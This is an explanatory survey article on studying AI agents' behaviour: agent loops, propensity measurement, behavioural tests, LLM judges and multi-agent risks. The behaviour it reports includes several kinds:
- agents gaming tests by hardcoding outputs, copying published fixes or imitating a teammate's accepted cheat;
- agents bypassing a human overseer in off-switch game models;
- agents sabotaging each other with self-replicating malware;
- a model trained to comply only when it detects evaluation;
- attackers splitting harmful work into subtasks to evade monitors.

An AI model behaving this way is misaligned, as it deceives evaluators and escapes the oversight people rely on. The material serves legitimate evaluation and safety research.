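# The behavioural science of AI agents: how deployed agents act across settings and with one another

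## What changes when a chatbot becomes an agent

The behavioural science of AI agents studies what AI systems do when they act over many steps, under which conditions they do it, and how their behaviour changes when they interact with people and other agents. An AI agent here means a language model (a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece) that runs in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and continues towards a goal. The field is young and takes its methods from psychology, economics and the study of animals. Researchers proposed a science of machine behaviour in 2019, and a programme specifically for agents followed in 2025.

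A chatbot gives an answer and a person decides what to do with it, so a wrong answer does no harm until someone acts on it. With an agent, software carries out what the model writes, often within a second and without anyone having to read it first.

### The agent loop

A programmer might give an agent an ordinary job, such as fixing a bug that makes an online shop charge some customers twice for delivery when they enter a discount code.

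The request goes first to the scaffold, the software around the model. The scaffold combines standing instructions, a list of tools (open a file, change a file, run a command) and the programmer's request into one long text and sends it to the model. The model returns more text, which includes a tool call in a fixed format to run the shop's automatic tests. So far the model has only written text. The scaffold finds the call, runs the tests and adds the result (211 tests pass and one fails) to the end of the text. Then it sends the whole text back to the model, and the next round begins.

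Each round of the loop is a step. In the next steps, the model may open the file that calculates delivery charges, change a line and rerun the tests, and a different test may then fail. The loop ends when the model returns a plain message instead of a tool call, when the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, time or money, or when the programmer interrupts.

An agent's environment is everything it can observe or act on during a run, including the files, the tests, the programmer, any other agent working on the same code, and the customer database if the scaffold gives access to it. The trajectory is the full record of the run, from the request to the last message. It contains the agent's observations, its actions in order, and the model's written reasoning where the developer makes it visible.

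An agent's early actions shape its later ones because every result is added to the text it works from. If the agent settles on the wrong file at step 4, it may use the next forty steps trying to fix code that already worked. Long conversations with a chatbot drift in a similar way, but a person reads each reply before the chatbot writes the next.

### Behaviour, capability and propensity

An agent's behaviour is the pattern of actions that arises as it interacts with its environment. Capability is what the agent can do when it tries. Propensity is how often it does something under stated conditions without being forced to.

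The last two call for different measurements. To learn whether an agent can repair the delivery bug, a tester gives it good tools, clear instructions and several attempts. One genuine repair is enough to show that it can. Measuring how prone the same agent is to rewriting the failing test so that it passes requires many runs, without any hint that it could do so, and the tester must report the rate and the conditions. A low rate can have several causes. The agent may leave the customer database alone because nothing in its training or instructions inclines it to go there, or only because it cannot work out the password. If only the password is stopping it, a more capable model could start entering the database immediately.

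An agent's propensities also depend on both the model and the scaffold. The model turns text into probabilities for what comes next, while the scaffold determines what text the model gets and which of its outputs have any effect. Suppose the repair needs a database password that the agent lacks. One scaffold includes a tool for asking the programmer questions, so the agent asks and waits. Another has no such tool, and its standing instructions are to finish without interrupting anyone. The same model can now mainly either give up or search for the password in files that nobody mentioned. The scaffold's handling of memory matters too. When the text grows too long for the model to take in, a scaffold may replace the older parts with a summary. If the summary omits the programmer's early remark that the payments table is off limits, that information is no longer available to the model at step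 200.

Even measurements of bare capability depend on the scaffold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the scaffold that handles tool calls. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, compare the model to a brain, which makes action possible without determining it. If anything, the comparison is too weak, because a single model, unlike a brain with its one body, can run under thousands of scaffolds at once.

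### What only a trajectory shows

An answer can be right or wrong, fair or biased. An agent's trajectory has other properties too, some of which matter more to the shop than whether the agent fixed the bug.

Checking only the code an agent leaves behind can miss the order of its actions and their side effects. An agent that copies a database before changing it and one that copies it afterwards perform the same two actions and may leave the same code, but only the first could have undone a mistake. An agent that corrects a delivery charge may also have upgraded a library that a different team relies on, or left a test account open to anyone who finds it.

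Differences between agents are easier to see when a task goes wrong. After a third failed repair, an agent may try a new idea, repeat the old one, report that it is stuck, or start weakening the tests. People generally want an agent to persist until it meets a barrier that somebody put there on purpose. But an access restriction often reaches the model as an error message in the same form as the one for a mistyped file name. An observer can tell whether the agent treats the two differently only by looking at what it does next.

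An agent can ask for permission too often or too rarely. One that asks before opening each file wears out the programmer, who soon approves everything unread, while one that never asks leaves the programmer to discover the consequences. It is therefore more useful to measure which actions prompt a request than to count the requests. Measurements of stopping should likewise distinguish between an agent that halts when the work is complete, one that halts early but claims the work is complete, and one that continues after the programmer has told it to stop.

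An agent may also have to deal with other agents. If a second agent is editing the same file, the first may wait, send a message, overwrite the changes, or take instructions from the second as though they came from the programmer. Well-known measurements of agents have left this out. None of METR's original tasks involved interaction with other autonomous agents, and very few punished mistakes, according to METR's own list of ways the tasks differed from real work, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. Those tasks could still measure capability at software work, but a task score alone cannot show how an agent behaved.

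### Small chances over long runs

Suppose that at each step an agent has a 0.1% chance of some unwanted act, such as running a destructive command without asking. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, 0.1% means one bad answer in a thousand. An agent that takes 500 steps has to get through all 500 without the act. If the steps are independent, the chance of a clean run is 0.999 multiplied by itself 500 times, which is about 0.61, and so

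P(at least one unwanted act) = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^500 ≈ 0.39.

About 39% of runs contain the act at least once. The figure is 5% for runs of 50 steps and 86% for runs of 2,000 steps. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate per step is below 0.1% needs roughly 3,000 independent steps in a row without the act.

In a real run, the steps depend on one another, because each one starts from a text that contains all the earlier ones. If the act happens only in the one run out of ten where the agent comes up against a missing password, and the chance in those runs is 1% at each step, the average over all steps is still 0.1%, and a thousand runs still contain about 500 unwanted acts. But those acts fall in about 99 runs, instead of the 394 expected if the steps were independent. With an average of 0.1% at every step, the share of affected runs can in principle range from 0.1%, if the acts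 are all concentrated in the same few runs, to 50%, if no run contains more than one.

The 39% figure therefore depends on how the 0.1% was measured. If 0.1% is the chance of the act at each step of a run that has not yet contained one, the 39% holds, whatever the first act leads to afterwards. If a tester divided the number of acts by the number of steps, clustering of acts within the same runs will usually put the share of affected runs below 39%. If the tester counted only in short runs, the figure for long runs may be too low. For example, if the chance doubles to 0.2% after step 250, because by then the agent has failed repeatedly or a summary has dropped an early instruction, 53% of the 500-step runs would contain the act.

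Agents now take on jobs long enough for this to matter. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's coding agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. The agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. These figures are OpenAI's measurements of its own staff's work. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds from the same report that agents' work rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour working days per researcher per day, and that more than two thirds of the researchers were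 running at least four agents at once. It also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed the mix of tasks they hand over as the models improved.

Tests outside the company give higher figures. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relies on a report in The Information for the claim that METR's November 2026 update puts recent models at tasks that take a person about one working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, treats the gap between such benchmark results and data from inside OpenAI and Google as evidence that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents manage in messy real work. This objection concerns how often agents succeed, but an agent that fails at a four-hour task may still have taken hundreds of steps, each of which can have consequences.

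### From animal behaviour to agent behaviour

In 1963 the biologist Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the study of animal behaviour), set out four questions to ask about any behaviour: what triggers and produces it, how the individual acquires it, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved. The questions complement each other, so a full explanation of a bird's song must cover both how the bird learned it and how the species came to have it.

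The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan began to wonder why only computer scientists were studying AI algorithms. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he came to see the subject as behaviour in a new ecosystem, and gathered 22 colleagues from fields including robotics and anthropology to argue the case. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), a review in Nature, calls for the study of intelligent machines "not as engineering artefacts, but as a class of actors" with their own patterns of behaviour and ecology. In the review, "AI agent" covers far more than language models, including simple trading programs.

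Rahwan and colleagues apply Tinbergen's questions to machines, and the questions fit the shop's agent fairly well. Suppose the agent rewrites the failing test instead of repairing the code. The mechanism is whatever in the text and the model produced that action at that step. The development is the training that gave the model the habit, perhaps by rewarding passing tests. The function is why the behaviour persists. Customers may prefer agents that report success, and developers copy what sells. The evolution is the longer history of designs and datasets that each new system inherits. Rahwan and colleagues note that the analogy is limited because an animal passes a trait to its offspring, whereas one software update can put a new behaviour into millions of cars at once. A researcher can also restart an agent from the same position a thousand times, which no ethologist can do with a gull,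 but only while the developer keeps the model available. Some of the models missing from METR's re-estimates were no longer open to the public.

The 2019 review also explains why engineers' usual methods fall short. Builders use benchmarks to raise a system's score, and they are rarely trained to run behavioural experiments or draw causal conclusions from observation. Behavioural scientists have that training but often cannot judge the technology. Rahwan and colleagues want randomised experiments, observational studies and population statistics at the centre of the field. They distinguish comparing one machine across several conditions from comparing several machines in one condition, and they separate three scales: single machines, collectives of machines, and mixed groups of machines and people. The programme has since entered the teaching literature. A chapter of *Agentic Large Language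 Models* (2026) on studying the behaviour of such systems starts from the 2019 definition.

In June 2025 Zhang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, applied the idea to agents built on language models. They contrast two approaches to studying AI. In the model-centric approach, researchers examine architecture, weights and training objectives, and treat the model as a fixed function they can analyse. In the behavioural approach, they observe what an agent does in context, intervene to test hypotheses, and aim to predict and shape its conduct. Zhang and colleagues present the behavioural approach as a complement to the study of internals. Researchers can use both on the same problem. A behavioural experiment may establish that a missing password sets off the search through private files, and work on internals may explain how the model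 arrives at that choice.

One framework sorts the influences on a single agent into three groups, drawing on social cognitive theory, a psychological account in which person, surroundings and experience act on one another. Intrinsic attributes include the agent's patterns of reasoning, biases and responses to emotion. Environmental constraints are the cultural and institutional norms and rules around it. Behavioural feedback comes from the agent's own actions, from other agents and from people. In one simulation given as an example of feedback, agents started out in zero-sum competition and gradually learned to cooperate. Scaffolds such as memory and tools have no obvious place among the three groups, since they are neither traits of the model nor norms of a society. Yet they can determine whether a shop's agent asks for a password or goes looking for one.

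The framework is sounder than some of the findings it organises. Many of the single-agent findings come from GPT-4-generation models that answered test questions or played short games, without tools or long trajectories. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Mozikov and colleagues as evidence both that emotions sway models' decisions much as they sway people's and that many models have emotional tendencies unlike those of people. Both may be true of different models or different games, in which case a label such as "human-like" means little unless the writer states the model, the task and the conditions.

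## Why a task score does not show how an agent behaved

Two negotiators can win the same discount for a client, one by finding out what the other side values and one by making threats. Systems theorists call it equifinality when different paths lead to the same end state. In *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) start from such a pair and argue that researchers should study AI agents as they study people and animals, by observing what they do, changing their circumstances and interpreting how their behaviour differs.

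### The argument

A spam filter turns a message into a label, so we can learn most of what we need to know about it by counting correct labels. An agent, however, takes many steps, so it can reach the same result in many ways.

Agents with equal scores may have used different strategies. Cherep and colleagues imagine a customer service agent that asks about each complaint and works out a solution, and another that immediately refunds everyone. Both earn "satisfied" ratings. A shopping agent that recommends whatever has the best reviews may sell as much as one that works out what the customer wants, because customers can't check all the alternatives.

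Two agents can earn the same task score while behaving differently, but this is a problem only if the difference matters later or in other settings. For example, a customer service agent that gives instant refunds may encourage opportunistic complaints. Robotics offers firmer evidence than this invented case. Cherep and colleagues cite an experiment by Seyde and colleagues (2021), in which controllers limited to full power or none matched the benchmark scores of ordinary controllers, although such switching can damage a physical robot. In another experiment, by Raffin and colleagues (2023), simple oscillators that ignored the robot's sensors competed well with learned walking controllers. When the sensors were noisy, the learned controllers became much worse, while the oscillators kept working.

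Anyone who wants to know an agent's strategy therefore has to measure more than the outcome. Cherep and colleagues argue that even someone who cares only about results has reason to study the process, because it is often the best guide to what results an agent will produce under new conditions. How often this holds for language-model agents is an empirical question that their scenarios do not settle.

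In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) show that agents with equal task scores can behave differently. They ran three models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and retail customers under written company rules. They checked each run scored as a success for six kinds of fault, such as breaking a rule, misstating a rule or inventing data. Depending on the model and the domain, 27% to 78% of successes contained at least one fault. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded in 68% of runs and Kimi-K2-Thinking in 61%, but when only faultless successes counted, Mistral-Large-3 fell to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking to 27%. The check treats all faults as equally serious, so a run is disqualified whether the agent leaves a question unanswered or gives a forbidden refund.

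### The argument in symbols

Let π stand for an agent's policy, meaning the way it chooses actions given what it has observed. M(π) is its score, and φ(π) is some property that the score does not report directly, such as robustness or decision strategy. The metric M fails to identify φ if there are two policies for which

M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B).

One such pair is enough. A behavioural test B is a measurement derived from trajectories that differs whenever the property does:

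φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B) ⇒ B(π_A) ≠ B(π_B).

Two agents with the same B must then have the same φ, though agents can share φ and still differ in B. A complete record of both agents' actions would satisfy the formula for any property that shows in those actions, but it would also distinguish two agents that differ only in how they name their variables. A useful test therefore also needs a rule for determining φ from B, which the definition does not specify.

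If different ways of responding produce the same answers on a test, adding more questions of the same kind will not distinguish them. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (2026) shows this for reasoning tests by comparing seven fixed ways of responding, without running a model. They include an ideal one that updates its answer when a relevant fact changes, one that never updates, and one that reacts to any edit. All seven give identical answers to the unedited questions, so even a million such questions would not separate them. Adding both edits that change a relevant fact and sham edits that do not separates all seven.

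### The debugging example

In one of Cherep and colleagues' scenarios, two agents are asked to fix a bug and are scored on whether all the provided tests pass. One hardcodes the cases the tests cover, and the other repairs the underlying fault.

This example returns to the online shop's delivery bug, with invented numbers. The agents can see 212 tests, and the only one that fails is an order for €40 with the code SPRING10. Agent A adds a line that returns the right charge only for that total and code. Agent B finds that the program adds the delivery charge again whenever a discount makes it recalculate the bill, and removes the second charge. The tester then writes 50 new orders with other totals, codes and destinations, 30 of which trigger the original bug.

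| Program | Visible tests passed | Altered orders charged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 211 of 212 | 20 of 50 |
| After agent A | 212 of 212 | 20 of 50 |
| After agent B | 212 of 212 | 49 of 50 |

Both agents have the same M. B is the share of altered orders that each agent's program charges correctly, which is 40% for agent A and 98% for the other agent. Agent A's program is as faulty as the one it was asked to repair, except on the single order in the visible test.

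Here a reader could also spot the trick in the finished code, as Cherep and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest measuring the size of the edits, the complexity of their conditions and their level of abstraction. These measures are weaker clues than altered inputs, because a correct repair also needs a special case if the courier really does charge double for some islands.

### Would a better benchmark be enough?

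A benchmark designer could reply that the 50 altered orders belong in the benchmark. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Agents see tests of single features, while hidden tests combine the same features as a user would. The difference between the two pass rates measures reward hacking, which means raising the score in ways that undermine the intended goal.

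Almost all agents got nearly full marks on the visible tests. When one task called for a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex instead stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. The table scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

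Hidden tests can expose cheating, but a gap between visible and hidden test scores is not enough to identify it. On a database task, agents wrote features that worked individually but failed together, so they scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, though they note that it was not deliberate. A 65-point gap can come from an agent that games tests or from one that cannot design a database, and someone has to read the code or the trajectory to find out which. Showing the agents harder tests reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

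Some conduct leaves no trace in the finished product. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes cases of coding agents that searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the exact title of the problem they had to solve, or retrieved the published fix. A copied fix can pass every hidden test, and only the record of the agent's commands shows where it came from. Looking up a fix might be sensible in ordinary work, but on a benchmark it ruins the measurement of what the agent can do by itself.

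Cherep and colleagues argue that reporting several scores side by side, such as speed, cost and safety, would still be insufficient, because two agents can tie on every score and differ in strategy, and nobody can add a score for a property before finding it and working out how to measure it. This implies that a benchmark can include a behavioural test once the test exists, much as Cao and colleagues count only faultless successes. Benchmark builders also increasingly read trajectories. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that agents with identical accuracy could carry very different risks, and its automated reading of logs uncovered a major bug in one of its own scaffolds. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) proposes making such reading standard. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much effort to put into looking for properties that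 no score yet covers.

Cherep and colleagues argue that a reward may teach an agent good behaviour without showing an evaluator how the agent earns it. They are answering the view, which they trace to Silver and colleagues (2021), that a well-designed reward is enough to produce intelligent behaviour. The compiler task did have a bad reward, but a good one would have had to rank the genuine compiler that scored 53% above the table that scored 97%. To write that reward, someone would have had to foresee such tables or discover them. Such discoveries can later become training signals.

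### Reading strategy from actions

One of three lines of research that Cherep and colleagues propose is to infer an agent's aims, constraints and rules of thumb from its sequence of actions. In their earlier experiments on multi-step choices, they could tell from the action sequences whether an agent looked for the best option or settled for one that was good enough. They also found brittle shortcuts that did not always lower the agents' payoffs.

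Researchers have to name a property before they can test for it. Cao and colleagues could take theirs from written company rules, but most everyday tasks have no such rules. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead built a list from the trajectories. Three researchers, each working for more than 20 hours, and three language models compared 408 runs by eight models and proposed 716 ways in which the runs differed. Merging these left 23, such as when an agent asks the user questions and whether it states its assumptions. On new tasks, a simple classifier that saw only a run's labels for these 23 differences could tell which of two models had produced it 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the models about their habits could not replace examining their runs, because their answers matched their usual conduct on only about half of the 23 points. Since the method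 collects only differences between models, it would miss a fault that all eight share.

People cannot read thousands of trajectories, so researchers use other language models to read them. In the main AgentHabit study, an automated judge labelled 4,644 runs. It had agreed with the majority of human labellers in 83.5% of the cases used to check it. Song and colleagues limited each run to at most two rounds of revision, partly to make the runs easier for the judge to label.

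Judges do best on simple questions. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods, each run on five models, on whether agents that operate phones had completed their tasks. Measured against human labels for 931 trajectories, accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. Pairs of human labellers agreed 88% of the time before discussing their differences, so the best judges had little room to improve. Even so, a judge that misjudges 10% to 15% of runs can change the ranking of agents substantially. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), judges agreed closely with people about an agent's file reads but struggled to determine whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action in a long log.

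Results on reward hacking vary even more. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave judges each problem and the agent's final code. On clearly specified problems, GPT-5 as a judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case. But the dataset held only 12 true cases. People also reviewed mainly solutions that an automated check had flagged, so cases that every check missed would not be counted. Hidden tests were less reliable than the judges, because three solutions that used a shortcut instead of a general method passed all of them.

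In *BenchShield* (2026), by contrast, a judge that saw the task, the trajectory and the recorded outcome was right 36% of the time. It missed 65% of the hacked runs and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate ones. *BenchShield* concludes that a trajectory alone carries too little information. Accuracy so far below chance also suggests that something in the transcripts misled the judge. Hardcoded answers are visible in the final code, but establishing whether an exploit affected the score may require the grader's source code and records from outside the agent's view.

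Judges' mistakes also follow patterns. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports that judges were too trusting when the user in the transcript agreed with the agent or when the agent seemed aware of what it was doing. They also often mistook hollow solutions for poor engineering. Averaging over more runs does not remove these errors, and an agent that explains itself well may look more honest than it is.

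Rare behaviour is even harder to detect reliably. Suppose 2% of runs contain hardcoding, and a judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In a thousand runs, it will flag 67, only 18 of them correctly. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes among its open questions how quickly judges get worse as transcripts grow longer.

### Varying the environment

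In a second line of research, researchers change one feature of the environment at a time and keep everything else fixed. Cherep, Singh and colleagues have done this in a web shop. If the agent's choices change, the altered feature is the cause. Testers can also check whether an agent behaves consistently across settings, for example whether one that avoids risk when shopping also avoids it when investing.

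In the formula, B is an exact function of the policy, but testers can only estimate it from a limited number of runs. The 50 altered orders above tested one repair by each agent, and in another run agent A might have found the real fault. Suppose, again with constructed numbers, that each agent repairs the bug 20 times, and that agent A hardcodes in 12 runs and agent B in 3. The 95% confidence intervals for their hardcoding rates are roughly 39% to 78% for A and 5% to 36% for B, so they only just avoid overlapping.

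Detecting smaller differences between agents takes far more runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that a tester needs about 9 runs per agent to reliably detect a difference of two percentage points in success rate, and 36 to detect a difference of one point. Judging by the description in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), each run appears to be a pass through all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, so 36 runs would come to 18,000 attempts per agent.

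Repeating a test under one condition does not show how an agent would behave under another. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. GPT-5.4 hacked the reward in 62% of runs under the basic prompt and in 38% when the prompt added a rule about valid solutions. For a DeepSeek model, the figures were 51% and 59%. A tester who used only the basic prompt would probably have concluded that GPT-5.4 was more prone to reward hacking, though the margins of error overlap. With the rule added, the DeepSeek model was clearly worse. The formula treats φ as a property of the policy alone, although Cherep and colleagues themselves conclude that researchers should study the agent in its environment.

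This gap in coverage is the best argument for prioritising interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies the identification argument to behavioural tests themselves. If a model can pick up signs that it is being tested, a policy that always complies and one that complies only when those signs are present may produce identical results in every test. A finite set of tests then narrows the candidates to a group of policies, but does not identify which one the model follows. To show that such policies exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit. Because the training deliberately produced this behaviour, the result does not show how often such policies arise in ordinary training.

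Like Zhang and colleagues, Cherep and colleagues see studying behaviour and studying a model's internals as complementary, and they add that findings about internals are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across settings. Santos-Grueiro's result is consistent with this view. It shows that observed behaviour can be insufficient evidence, but not that current methods can recover the missing evidence from a model's internals, and he still regards behavioural tests as informative about the conditions they cover.

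### Adding other agents

The third line of research studies how agents behave among other agents. An otherwise cautious agent may take more risks when it has competitors, and they may adjust to it, so a tester has to describe how each agent behaves given what the others do. The number of cases rises quickly, since ten agents make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three even if the task and prompt stay the same.

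## Why testing single agents does not settle how groups behave

All those pairs and triples need testing because a group inherits only some of its members' properties. If no agent in the online shop can reach the customer database, even through another agent, then the group cannot reach it either. But a group may also lack a property that every member has, or have one that no member has.

Suppose two agents repair the delivery bug at the same time. One removes the second delivery charge, and the other subtracts one delivery charge at the checkout. Each repair is correct by itself, but together they give customers free delivery.

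The reverse happened in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers had Claude split the work into harmless-looking subtasks and gave these to other Claude agents, so the group did harm that was not visible in any one subtask. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors fail against this tactic if they read each agent's trajectory separately.

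### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into three types. The two repairs are a case of miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals fail to act together. In conflict, agents with incompatible goals obstruct or harm one another. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents sharing a codebase had orders to convert it to different programming languages. They tried to shut each other down, and some resorted to self-replicating malware.

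Collusion is cooperation against the rules or against the interests of the people the agents serve. Hammond and colleagues give petrol pricing in Germany as an example. Pricing programs at rival stations can keep prices high without exchanging messages if each learns that the other will immediately match any cut.

The same classification has seven risk factors, which the table illustrates with invented cases from the shop.

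| Risk factor | How it might arise in the shop |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Only one agent knows that the payments table is off limits |
| Network effects | A fault in one agent's code reaches every agent that builds on it |
| Selection pressures | The shop keeps the agents that report the most success, honest or not |
| Destabilising dynamics | Two pricing agents react to each other until a kettle costs €9,000 |
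| Commitment and trust | Two agents each refuse to release a file before the other does |
| Emergent agency | The group pursues an aim that nobody gave to any member |
| Multi-agent security | An intruder controls one agent and uses it to instruct the rest |

Training agents to avoid one type of failure can make another more likely. Anderson points out that agents trained to defer to other agents may collude more easily, while those trained to resist manipulation may stick to their own goals and come into conflict.

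### Agents that accept correction only when alone

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) showed why an agent that is unsure what people want may prefer to be corrigible. The agent can act, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. Suppose it believes an action has a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 10. Acting is then worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average if the person knows the true value and always decides correctly, because the person will stop the action whenever it would lose 10.

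Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, build on a version in which the person sometimes makes mistakes. If the true value of the action is u, the person approves it with probability

P(approve) = e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to wait as long as |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). Beyond that limit it is confident enough to decide for itself.

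With two agents, the model also assumes that they choose at the same moment and cannot communicate. Both receive the same payoff, but they may disagree about what it will be, and each knows the other's beliefs. One person oversees them both and knows the true payoffs.

An agent is individually corrigible if it prefers to wait when the other agent is off. For the group to be corrigible, both agents waiting must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing only its own choice. There must also be no equilibrium in which an agent would rather act or switch off than wait.

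In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign under one marketing manager. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the joint payoff is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. The expected gain of 0.48 is below the limit for waiting, 0.5, so both agents are individually corrigible. The table gives each agent's expected payoff, with agent 1's first.

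| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching its campaign without asking the manager. Agent 2 then also does better by launching (0.10) than by waiting (0.03). Once agent 2 launches, agent 1 still does better by launching (−0.10) than by waiting (−0.18). Both agents therefore bypass the manager, although each would have a higher expected payoff if both waited.

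This happens because sharing the budget removes two thirds of the variance in agent 1's gain but only a fifth of the expected gain. When agent 2 launches, agent 1 contributes the joint payoff minus u₂, or 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. By agent 1's beliefs, this contribution has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32, which lowers the limit for waiting to 0.16. The mean is now above the limit, so agent 1 is confident enough to act without asking.

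If the payoffs add up to u₁ + u₂, agent 1 adds u₁ to the total whatever agent 2 does. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigible agents then form corrigible groups of any size. They call this case a knife-edge, because a bonus of 0.15 for running both campaigns would push an agent with μ = 0.4 past the limit. An agent with μ = 0.1 would still wait, so a small departure from addition removes the guarantee, but some groups would behave as before.

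The result also depends on the manager's mistakes. With β = 1, the manager has about a 27% chance of approving a campaign that would lose 1. If the manager always picked the best available option, waiting would never be worse than acting. The proof concerns idealised agents that maximise expected payoff and can override an off switch, and no language models were tested. The model does not cover agents that wait because they were trained to, regardless of the payoff they expect.

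An earlier version of Agrawal and colleagues' paper used a different example, in which the AI systems of two rival nations respond to a cyber threat. Each side gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act, while a side that acts alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. A believable assurance that the other side will wait would be enough for both to wait, since a side gets less by acting alone than by waiting together. In the advertising example, a promise would have to be binding, because agent 1 gains by breaking it.

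In earlier work on narrower cases, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) found in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* that a defending agent is typically more willing to ask a person when it is less sure which game it is playing, but never asks a person who would reliably choose the worse option.

### When many agents fail at once

Suppose 100 agents each fail 1% of the time, so that on average one fails per trial. If they fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same trial is

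P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100−k) ≈ 0.000000076, summing from k = 10 to k = 100,

or about once in 13 million trials. If a single shared cause lies behind every failure, all 100 agents fail together in 1% of trials and none fail in the others. A tester who examines one agent at a time will measure a 1% failure rate in both cases.

The shared cause can be rare. Suppose it occurs in one trial in a thousand and makes all 100 agents fail, while the other nine tenths of failures are independent. The average failure rate is still 1%, but ten or more agents now fail together about 13,000 times as often as they would if all failures were independent. Some correlation is likely whenever the agents are copies of one model, since copies often make the same choice in the same situation.

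Anderson proposes two ways many agents could start to misbehave together. In the first, behaviour spreads from agent to agent, as it seems to have done in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. In the second, agents that never communicate encounter the same feature of their environment. For example, a hundred agents might read the same misleading passage in a company's code repository.

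Anderson argues for the second route without measuring it, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives it some experimental support. Agents received programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking a rule in their instructions. Of the agents that worked in teams but had not yet seen a teammate's code, 4 of 68 cheated. The rate was 30 of 68 among single agents, which had also seen no other agent's work, but whose instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted. An operator who puts that sentence into every agent's instructions gives them a shared cause of failure.

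### Cheating that spreads through shared work

Vaid's main experiments tested whether cheating spreads between agents. Teams shared a file that showed each member's code and whether it had been accepted. When the file contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated. After it showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw this cheated. The same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, had cheated in 7% of cases when working alone, so a test of single agents would have missed most of the problem.

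The team instructions also contained the sentence about acceptance, which could account for some of the difference. Removing that sentence reduced the number of agents that copied the cheat from 81 to 68 out of 84, so seeing the cheat mattered even without the sentence.

Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copy an accepted cheat, and both may be right. Agents may take the acceptance as permission, or they may learn from the cheat how to pass a test that every correct solution fails. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an audit note said that the acceptance had been reversed, which suggests that permission matters. The copying that remained fits the second explanation.

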